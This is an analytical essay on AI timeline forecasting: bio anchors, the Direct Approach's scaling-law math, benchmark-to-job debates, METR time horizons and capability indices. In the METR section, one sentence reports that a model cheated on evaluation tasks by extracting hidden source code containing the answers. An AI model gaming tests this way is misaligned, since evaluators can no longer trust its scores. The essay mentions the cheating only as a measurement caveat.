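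A task's horizon also depends on how a developer trains for it. A language model that predicts the last line of a proof gets feedback after a few tokens, but it can predict that line well only by following the whole proof. If that skill carries over to writing proofs, the model has learned a long task with the compute needed for a short one. Otherwise, the developer may need long training episodes. No one could tell from the loss curves of 2020 whether the skill would carry over, and the compute required differs by several orders of magnitude between the two cases.

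In August 2022 Cotra brought her median forecast forward to around 2040, partly because she now found training on short horizons, which needs less compute, more plausible. She had also lowered her bar somewhat, to AI that could automate AI research.

Some of her other inputs have held up better than others. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* reports a comparison with data from 2020 to 2025, which found that she had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms). Underestimating this growth makes the forecast too late whatever the horizon is, so faster progress than she forecast would not show that her short horizons were right.

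### Telling a model's text from a person's

Barnett had tried a more direct extrapolation in 2021, when he extended the trend in models' perplexity to an estimate of human level, much as Branwen had done. In the blog post *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, he explained that he had in effect equated human level with the entropy of text, a loss floor that a model reaches only with infinite compute according to the Chinchilla formula. The useful question was how close to that floor a model needs to get.

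In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) tried to get from prediction to long tasks with a version of the Turing test, a method they called the Direct Approach. A judge reads a text one token at a time and decides whether a person or a model wrote it. An ideal judge knows the probability that people and the model would each give to every token. Suppose the text begins "It was raining, so she", and the next token is "took", which people write a quarter of the time and the model a sixteenth of the time. The odds move from even to four to one in favor of a person. If the model is twice as likely as people to write the token after that, the odds fall to two to one. The judge keeps multiplying these ratios until the odds favor one answer strongly enough.

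Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying ratios. When the text is human, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by the model's loss minus the entropy of the text. If the fitted floor equals the entropy, this difference is the reducible loss. The number of tokens the judge needs is therefore approximately

tokens ≈ ln(odds) / reducible loss

with the loss in nats per token, the form that Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, uses. A judge who wants odds of 100 to 1 needs 4.6 nats of evidence, since ln(100) = 4.6. At a reducible loss of 0.1 nats that takes 46 tokens, at 0.01 it takes 460, and at 0.001 it takes 4,600.

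Barnett and Besiroglu's derivation is slightly more exact because it allows for a judge who reaches the wrong conclusion. This lowers the three figures by about 2%, and would lower them by 18% at odds of 10 to 1. The figures are all averages, because the odds fluctuate as the judge reads and some texts are easy to identify early.

Because tokens in a text depend on one another, the formula also needs language to be stationary, meaning that its statistics are the same wherever a reader starts, and ergodic, meaning that one very long text is representative of all texts. Barnett and Besiroglu made both assumptions, though they acknowledged that real language satisfies neither.

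A model's loss measures how well it predicts what people write, but a judge trying to detect a model reads what the model writes. The evidence per token in that case is a different quantity, which training does not measure. Liu's other simplification is to assume that the two quantities are about equal once the model is close to human, though they can differ a lot before that.

### The price of a longer text

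The Chinchilla formula converts reducible loss into compute. When a developer divides the compute budget C optimally between parameters and text, both reducible terms shrink at the same rate, and

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

where α and β are the exponents for model size and amount of text. The published values of 0.34 and 0.28 give an exponent of 0.154. A text ten times as long requires a tenth of the reducible loss, so it takes 10^(1/0.154), or about 3.3 million, times as much compute. With Epoch AI's re-fitted exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, the exponent is 0.178 and the factor falls to about 400,000.

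The next table applies both fits to an ideal judge who wants odds of 100 to 1.

| Reducible loss (nats per token) | Tokens the judge needs | Compute, original fit (operations) | Compute, Epoch AI's fit (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 7.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 0.01 | 460 | 5.7 × 10³² | 2.9 × 10³⁰ |
| 0.001 | 4,600 | 1.9 × 10³⁹ | 1.2 × 10³⁶ |

Re-fitting the same training runs lowers the compute requirement for the longest text by a factor of about 1,600. But compute still grows much faster with length than in Cotra's model, where a hundredfold longer horizon requires a hundred times as much. On the original fit, a hundredfold longer text requires about 10¹³ times as much. Cotra's extra compute accounts for the longer wait for feedback, while Barnett and Besiroglu's accounts for the accuracy a model needs at every token to keep its text from being distinguished from human writing.

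### Judges who miss most of the evidence

No real judge knows the exact probabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu assumed that a person's log odds move in the same direction as an ideal judge's, but more slowly by a constant factor, which they called the slowdown. With a slowdown of 10, the person needs ten times as many tokens as the ideal judge. A person who notices only a tenth of the evidence would, on average, need the same number.

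Nobody had measured the slowdown, so staff at Epoch AI guessed. Their median guess was 53, with 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290, according to Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which used the method to forecast dates. To estimate the length of text that would count as transformative, Epoch AI started from an average scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens, and used an 80% interval from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

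The table below shows how much compute a model needs before a judge takes 5,600 tokens to become 90% confident. Barnett and Besiroglu used the same 90% threshold for their plot of length against compute.

| Slowdown | Reducible loss (nats per token) | Compute, original fit (operations) | Compute, Epoch AI's fit (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ideal judge) | 0.0003 | 3.5 × 10⁴² | 7.6 × 10³⁸ |
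| 10 | 0.003 | 1.1 × 10³⁶ | 1.9 × 10³³ |
| 53 | 0.017 | 2.1 × 10³¹ | 1.6 × 10²⁹ |
| 290 | 0.091 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

Moving from the 15th to the 85th percentile of the slowdown changes the requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude on the original fit. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticized Cotra's anchors for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude, but their own guesses about the slowdown alone span nearly half that range. In the bottom right corner, the requirement is less than the estimated compute of GPT-4.

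Barnett suggested choosing the slowdown based on experience with existing models. Someone who thinks Chinchilla can reason coherently over the length of a tweet but not a short blog post would choose a value between 10 and 50. Using this kind of reasoning, he arrived at a central estimate of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ operations with 2022 algorithms, and 10⁴⁰ as a reasonable hard upper limit.

Liu used data from *Human or Not?*, an online game from 2023 in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. Players were right 60% to 70% of the time after about 30 to 50 tokens from each side, which corresponds to 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. On the original fit, GPT-4's reducible loss is 0.14 nats, so Liu estimated a slowdown of 5 to 14. The estimate is rough because the game mixed several bots and a chat is not a random piece of web text. If it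 is right, people are better judges than Epoch AI's median assumed, and passing a paper-length test takes tens of thousands of times more compute.

With a slowdown of 10, Liu calculated that a scaled-up GPT-4 able to write a passable 4,000-word paper would cost about 200 years of world output, and inferred that the first human-level AI would not be a scaled-up GPT. The result depends heavily on the fitted constants. With Epoch AI's constants and Liu's other assumptions unchanged, including a price of $10 million for GPT-4, the cost falls to about nine months of world output. That is still unaffordable for a single training run in 2024, but a few years of cheaper hardware and better algorithms could change that.

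### Why the result is supposed to be an upper bound

Barnett and Besiroglu argued that indistinguishability implies competence. If a chess program's moves are so human that a grandmaster needs 250 of them to identify it, most games will end before that, and the program must play about as well as a grandmaster. The reverse doesn't hold, since a program can play Go better than any person and still be easy to recognize. Competence may therefore require much less compute than imitation, and the compute for imitation is an upper bound. Barnett and Besiroglu did not expect anyone to build transformative AI by perfecting the imitation of human text.

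The bound is valid only if the scaling law continues to hold. In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere (2023) called the approach elegant and recommended publishing the report, but described its result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, two steps away from a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive.

The slowdown also weakens the argument for competence. A judge who uses one part in 290 of the evidence is easy to fool, which lowers the compute requirement, but fooling that judge is little evidence of competence. The judge might overlook an error in the middle of a derivation. Barnett and Besiroglu allowed for judges with tools and unlimited time, whose verdict would be much stronger evidence. Such judges would presumably have a small slowdown, and the table shows how much compute that would require.

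### The dates

Epoch AI converted compute into a date by adding projections for spending, hardware and algorithms, as Cotra had done. The model's early output illustrates how little the test constrained the answer. One reader noticed that the model gave a 12% chance that transformative AI already existed and an 11% chance that it would arrive between then and 2027. Barnett replied that he had set the inputs without considering whether they implied that it had already arrived.

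Epoch AI later adjusted for the fact that models trained with about 10²⁵ operations had not been transformative. It also lowered the requirement because it was an upper bound, reducing its distance from 10²⁵ on a logarithmic scale to five-sevenths, a fraction chosen by judgment. A requirement of 10³² operations, for example, becomes 10³⁰.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compared the 2023 defaults with the views of participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament. They included superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and experts on catastrophic risks, AI or other fields. Hadshar replaced only the inputs for spending and algorithmic progress.

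| Inputs | Median date | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's defaults in 2023 | 2036 | 70% |
| Superforecasters' inputs | 2065 | 38% |
| Experts' inputs | 2052 | 49% |
| Epoch AI's later defaults | 2029 | 85% |

Spending made the largest difference. By default, Epoch AI assumed it would grow by 34% to 91% a year, whereas the superforecasters' figures implied 6% to 11%. The last row comes from a later version of Epoch AI's model, with higher estimates for the growth of spending and algorithmic progress. The median moved by decades in one direction and seven years in the other, although no one had learned more about how well people can tell a model's text from a person's.

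The people who supplied the inputs did not believe the output either. With their inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly, the superforecasters put the chance of economic growth above 15% in a year at under 4%. Epoch AI also said the dates were not its overall view, and Besiroglu later gave timelines of 2045 or beyond in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away*.

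### What the floor leaves out

Readers of Barnett's post objected that the loss floor has nothing to do with human ability. Language models already predict tokens better than people, so these readers found it odd to look for human-level reasoning at a still lower loss. Barnett replied that they had misunderstood his method, which depends on whether a judge can tell a model's writing from a person's, not on which of them predicts better. Telling them apart can remain easy long after the model has become the better predictor. This answers the objection as stated, and it is why the evidence that refuted Branwen's threshold does not refute the Direct Approach.

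A related and more serious objection is that the fitted floor may lie above the entropy of the text. Barnett agreed that it probably does, partly because models have limited context windows. But he saw no problem in principle with treating the floor as entropy, provided the class of models is broad enough.

But the judge's evidence depends on the distance to the true entropy. If the floor is 0.05 nats above it, even an infinitely large model gives an ideal judge 0.05 nats of evidence per token, and the judge reaches odds of 100 to 1 after about 92 tokens. A person with a slowdown of 53 becomes 90% confident after about 1,900 tokens. No amount of compute could extend this to 5,600 tokens, so an upper bound calculated from the reducible loss would not hold.

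Estimates of the floor are far too imprecise to exclude this. A model with a measured loss of 1.83 nats is 0.14 above the original Chinchilla floor and 0.01 above Epoch AI's corrected one, so an ideal judge would need 33 tokens by the first estimate and 460 by the second. To say whether a model can pass as human for 4,600 tokens, a forecaster has to know the floor to about a thousandth of a nat, but the standard error of Epoch AI's fit is 30 times that. Sempere called the floor a "dangling parameter" because researchers can estimate it only together with all the other constants in the formula.

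### Writing a paper and doing the research

Other readers doubted that imitating papers amounts to doing science. Most research requires observing the world, and an important paper reports something no earlier paper contains. A paper's length may also be a poor guide to the length of the task. A physical law can fit on one line, but finding it means keeping many things in mind for a long time.

Barnett answered that a good paper results from all the steps of research, so a system that reliably produces good papers must be carrying out those steps. He said he was trying to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long sequences, rather than how hard it is to copy a distribution of texts. He conceded that he had assumed, without defending it, that good reasoning alone would quickly transform science or the economy, and that it might not.

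His first answer works only for a model that matches real papers in their results as well as their style. A model trained on text can learn what a table of measurements usually looks like without being able to predict what a new experiment would find. Its uncertainty about the result is then counted in the fitted floor as irreducible, although a laboratory could quickly reduce it by running the experiment. A model close to that floor might write a convincing paper with invented data, which the judge could detect only by repeating the experiment.

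Readers also pointed out that the Chinchilla law was fitted to general text. Adding more web pages to the training data may lower the average loss without making the model better at science. Barnett agreed that he needed a scaling law for scientific text but said he had no data for one.

An average loss can also hide rare but serious mistakes. Sempere gave the example of image generators that produce almost perfect pictures but occasionally get a hand wrong. A reducible loss of 0.001 nats per token could come from slight differences in wording spread evenly through a text, which would hardly affect its quality. It could also come from one glaring 5-nat error every 5,000 tokens, or about one per paper. The formula gives both kinds of model the same result, but only the first could replace a scientist. Sempere also doubted that human judges are merely slow. A judge who knew about the slowdown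 could correct for it, but real judges sometimes take evidence for a person as evidence for a machine.

Barnett and Besiroglu's best defense was that researchers could test much of this. They proposed showing volunteers a text one word at a time, paying them to identify its source quickly and accurately, and comparing their speed with that of an ideal judge. Liu pointed out that the ideal judge's speed would be hard to calculate because nobody knows the exact probabilities of human text. He suggested having people tell two language models apart instead. Barnett and Besiroglu also proposed applying the method to tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, where there are records of how much compute programs needed to match people.

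## From test scores to work and dates

Even a model that passed the tests in the previous section might not be one that a company could give a job to. Whether it could, and when, are the last two links in the chain. In 2020, Finnveden discussed them at length in the comments on his forecast with the language researcher who had questioned what the top of his vertical axis measures.

### Test scores and jobs

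Finnveden expected that developers could easily adapt a model with near-maximum scores to short tasks such as customer service, research assistance and routine programming. The researcher doubted this and first questioned the scores. By 2020 the model T5, which its developers had trained further on each task, had nearly reached the human score on SuperGLUE, but nobody thought it was transformative. The researcher wrote that when a model matches the human score, it means the humans are unreliable. The people who write the answer keys disagree with one another partly because they have no business reason or wider context to guide them.

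Accountability was another obstacle. Judges must explain their decisions and answer for them, and so must most employees, to a lesser extent. If software makes the decisions, all the responsibility for mistakes falls on the people who build and run it, and they may want fewer mistakes than they would accept from staff.

The researcher's last objection was about integration with other software, which depends on each component working exactly as described. A customer service agent has to look things up and take actions in a company's badly designed computer systems. To automate the job, the company would first have to put those systems and its policies into a form a model can operate. After that, a self-service web page might work just as well.

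Finnveden replied that people had been automating work for two hundred years with machines that can't be held responsible for anything. The researcher didn't accept the comparison, because engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular rule and fix it. Finnveden thought connecting a model to a company's software would take less than a year once models could handle ambiguous language.

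He also thought many uses could tolerate errors. A self-driving car needs to be right more than 99.99% of the time, but people use translation programs and spell-checkers that are right less than 99% of the time. Since researchers filter many tests for difficult questions, he guessed that 90% on most of them would mean at least 99% in ordinary use. The researcher disagreed, having seen models score high on a popular test of inference but fail on easy examples within five minutes of informal use.

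That guess matters a great deal for a job. A clerk who handles 50 requests a day makes five mistakes a day at 90% accuracy, one every two days at 99%, and one every twenty days at 99.9%. Whether an employer would accept any of these error rates depends on how much harm a mistake does and how easily someone notices it, and a test score measures neither.

Finnveden conceded that GPT-3 with a million times more compute would not decide what is news, whom to ask and which sources to trust as well as a human journalist does, and that automating routine tasks would not be transformative. But he would still expect faster progress in AI generally if someone told him that models would get near-perfect scores on dozens of tests in 2022 rather than 2032, which I think is about as much as the scores could support.

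The same issue came up in 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar puzzles, using software that rival developers could not access. With the test's neutral software, it scored 62.7%. The organizers said that even a near-perfect score would not prove general intelligence, because closed puzzles with fixed rules are not open-ended like the real world.

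### One set of scores and several dates

Even if everyone had agreed on the score at which a model could do a certain job, the date would still have been uncertain. GPT-3 and its smaller versions had shown what models can do only at losses of about 1.73 nats and above, and the job might require a much lower loss.

An example with invented scores shows how much this matters. A model with a loss of 2.3 nats scores 35% on some test, GPT-3 scores 55% at 1.73, and the job requires 90%. On the fitted GPT-3 curve, reaching a lower loss L takes (1.73/L)^(1/0.048) times GPT-3's compute. The forecaster now has to choose how to continue the scores:

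- On a straight line against the logarithm of the loss, the score reaches 90% at 1.05 nats.
- On an S-curve from 0% to 100%, it slows down near the top and reaches 90% at 0.86 nats.
- If the loss has a floor at 1.7 nats, either curve stops at about 56%.

The table converts these into waiting times from 2020 at two rates of growth. The faster rate is fivefold a year, which Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives for the largest training runs. The slower rate assumes a fixed budget and hardware that becomes ten times cheaper every 8.5 years, the middle of Cotra's range.

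| Assumption | Compute, as a multiple of GPT-3's | Wait at fivefold growth a year | Wait with a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 32,000 | 6.5 years | 38 years |
| S-curve | 1.9 million | 9 years | 53 years |
| Floor at 1.7 nats | no amount is enough | never | never |

Both curves fit both scores exactly, so the data can't be used to choose between them. The dates they give differ by 2.5 years if spending grows quickly and by 15 years if it doesn't. Even without the floor, the dates range from late 2026 to the 2070s.

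The scores would also be uncertain. On a test of 200 questions, the standard error of a 55% score is about 3.5 points. If GPT-3 scored 2 points higher, the compute required on the straight line would be 7,300 times GPT-3's, and if it scored 2 points lower, 198,000 times.

The required score matters even more. If 80% were enough for the job, the S-curve would require about 5,300 times GPT-3's compute instead of 1.9 million times. If scores follow compute rather than loss, as Finnveden expected them to once the loss leveled off, the floor makes no difference and the first two rows apply again.

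### What people concluded from the curves

With this much freedom, people who had read the same papers came to very different conclusions.

| Who | Conclusion | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | The laws break down by about 10⁴ PF-days, perhaps because models have learned all they can from text | Loss |
| Branwen | A model predicts text as well as a person in 2027 or 2038 | The human loss, and what matching it means |
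| FactorialCode | GPT-3 already predicts text better than people | The human loss |
| The forecaster who asked where people fall on the curve | Human-level AI comes somewhat later than he had thought | What beating people at prediction means |
| nost | Text alone won't take models much past GPT-3, and abilities may arrive too slowly to matter | Both loss and its meaning |
| Finnveden | Near-maximum scores cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices, and probably don't transform society | How scores follow loss |
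| Cotra | The median date for transformative AI is around 2050 | How much training long tasks need |
| The language researcher | Test scores are weak evidence about automation | What scores mean for work |

Some of these disagreements were about loss, such as whether it would keep following the compute law or how much text was left. Larger training runs with published losses could settle them, and the Chinchilla experiments partly did. The disagreement about the floor in the invented example is of this kind.

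The straight line and the S-curve predict different capabilities from the same loss, so knowing the loss of every future model would not settle the choice between them.

In late 2021 Branwen asked people who extrapolated loss to say at what loss a model could break into computers or earn enough to pay for the next reduction in loss. Defenders of extrapolation answered that they could forecast test scores and revenue directly, and challenged skeptics to name a measurable quantity that would jump. The skeptics replied that the important milestones don't appear on any chart. One argued that a smooth trend in brain size over a million years would not have revealed the date of the moon landing.

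### More ability at the same loss

Developers then found ways to make models more capable without improving their predictions of ordinary text. A model trained only on web pages may respond to "What is the capital of Mongolia?" with another quiz question, because web pages often list such questions together. That response can be a good prediction of the text even though it doesn't help someone who wants the answer. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on requests paired with good responses, so that it answers the question. This training isn't expected to lower the model's loss on web pages and may even raise it.

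Reinforcement learning rewards whatever leads to correct answers, whether or not a person would have written it. Developers also let models write out long chains of reasoning before answering. This uses more computing power but doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can't change the loss on a fixed text.

According to an October 2025 analysis of OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, giving the model 100 times as much computing power per problem raised its score on a mathematics competition from roughly 20% to 80%. On Finnveden's plot, those two scores would appear at the same loss. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score less, from about 33% to 66%.

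New reasoning techniques in 2024 also weakened the link between training compute and scores. According to Epoch AI, developers had typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, as on all later training. The new techniques improved later training so much that a model could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training could match $200 million of pre-training. Epoch AI based the factor of ten on limited data, and it varies between tests.

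Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Earlier GPT models had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ pre-training operations to continue the pattern.

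Someone forecasting from the 2020 curve would have wrongly predicted a fall in the score. On the GPT-3 curve, a tenfold cut in pre-training compute raises the loss by 12%. With the straight-line relation between loss and score, that would lower the score in the invented example by about 8 points.

Epoch AI did not expect this to last. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds little to the training bill while reinforcement learning is a small expense, but once it costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the whole bill by 5.5. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. A return to larger runs would not restore the old link, because forecasters would still need to know how developers divided the compute among pre-training, later training and reasoning at run time. The total is also hard to define when a large model writes training text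 for a smaller one.

### Extrapolating the length of tasks

Many forecasters now extrapolate the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed this measure when models were improving quickly but still couldn't reliably do the work of a remote assistant. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that models seemed to have more trouble with sequences of steps than with individual steps.

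METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it calculates a model's time horizon:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes its length. For some tasks, experts estimate the length instead.
2. The model attempts each task six times, with tools such as the ability to run code.
3. METR fits an S-curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer.
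4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The model usually finishes much faster than a person, and its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

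*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. By early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year. It took this to suggest a median of three years until human-level general AI, though its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

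Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings. That is about two years if the time horizon doubles every seven months, and just over a year if it doubles every four months, the pace given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These estimates are much firmer than any that could be made from loss in 2020. But they are for a 50% success rate on METR's kind of task, and the 80% horizons in the original study were about five times shorter.

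METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, but growing at similar rates. Models also do worse when tasks are messier and when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

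One of the measure's main authors warned, in a list of its limits published by METR (2026), against treating a horizon as the length of task a company can delegate. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds more than 98% of the time, which puts a number on the language researcher's point about reliability. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, but the original study had about 170 in total.

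The individual values are also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. METR (2026) explained in March that correcting one modeling mistake had lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the answer.

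The trend also does not determine a date by itself. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario AI 2027, called the measure the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. But the METR author points out that one parameter in the group's forecast, which controls how quickly the growth speeds up, can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. There is little data for choosing its value, just as there was little in 2020 for choosing between the straight line and the S-curve.

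METR has since tried to extend the measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented new evaluations with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

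### One scale for many tests

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests instead of measuring tasks by their length. It estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty and steepness by fitting S-curves to the reported scores. It can then compare models that have no tests in common, provided that other models' results link those tests. As scores on old tests reach the maximum, harder tests can extend the scale.

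Epoch AI gave GPT-5 a score of 150 on its index and, in September 2026, gave GPT-6 Astra 167. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two estimates of how fast scores are rising: 14 points a year since late 2024, from Epoch AI, and 16.4 points a year since August 2025, from OpenAI's internal version of the index. Neither estimate suggests that progress slowed when reinforcement learning became expensive.

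It is less clear how much improvement a point on the index represents. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a temperature scale does. A rise from 150 to 160 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 160 to 170, so a straight line on the index doesn't establish that capability is growing steadily. The index can still rank models fairly well, but a forecaster who wants a date has to decide which score corresponds to which kind of work.

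The rate may also change as AI speeds up AI research. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR put the range at 1.3 to 3 times and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. But the index contains tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Readers also can't examine most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

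### From completed tasks to value

By late 2026 OpenAI had begun to publish how its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, perform on its researchers' actual work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates the share of tasks they complete without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting an S-curve like METR's to the two figures for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. These estimates are very rough because they treat each range as a single length, but October's figure is far below the 16 hours that METR had measured for another company's model in May. Even so, the horizon doubled about every five months.

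The same curves give an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is almost no growth at the reliability many employers would want. These horizons are much shorter than the tasks OpenAI reported, and an S-curve with only two parameters can't fit high and low success rates separately. Still, the slow growth is consistent with Naam's findings. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that OpenAI's actual 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. Naam argues that forecasters should now rely on records of real work, which is messier than test tasks.

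As models improve, researchers may give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement in these records. The average success rate also combines very different kinds of work, since OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models.

A completed task isn't necessarily worth much, either. The agents' working time rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, but OpenAI's 16.4 index points a year are only 17% more than Epoch AI's 14. The difference should have been much larger if the agents' output turned directly into better models. However, the two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, and research done in October may not affect a model until months later. The comparison also can't show how fast OpenAI would have progressed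 without agents.

In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. Yet the researchers said that most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra had come from people, and they still considered themselves better than the agents at choosing which ideas to pursue. The METR author's list explains why a longer horizon doesn't translate directly into faster research. Someone has to write the instructions, wait for the result and check it. A model that needs help half as often may also fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes a person longer to fix.
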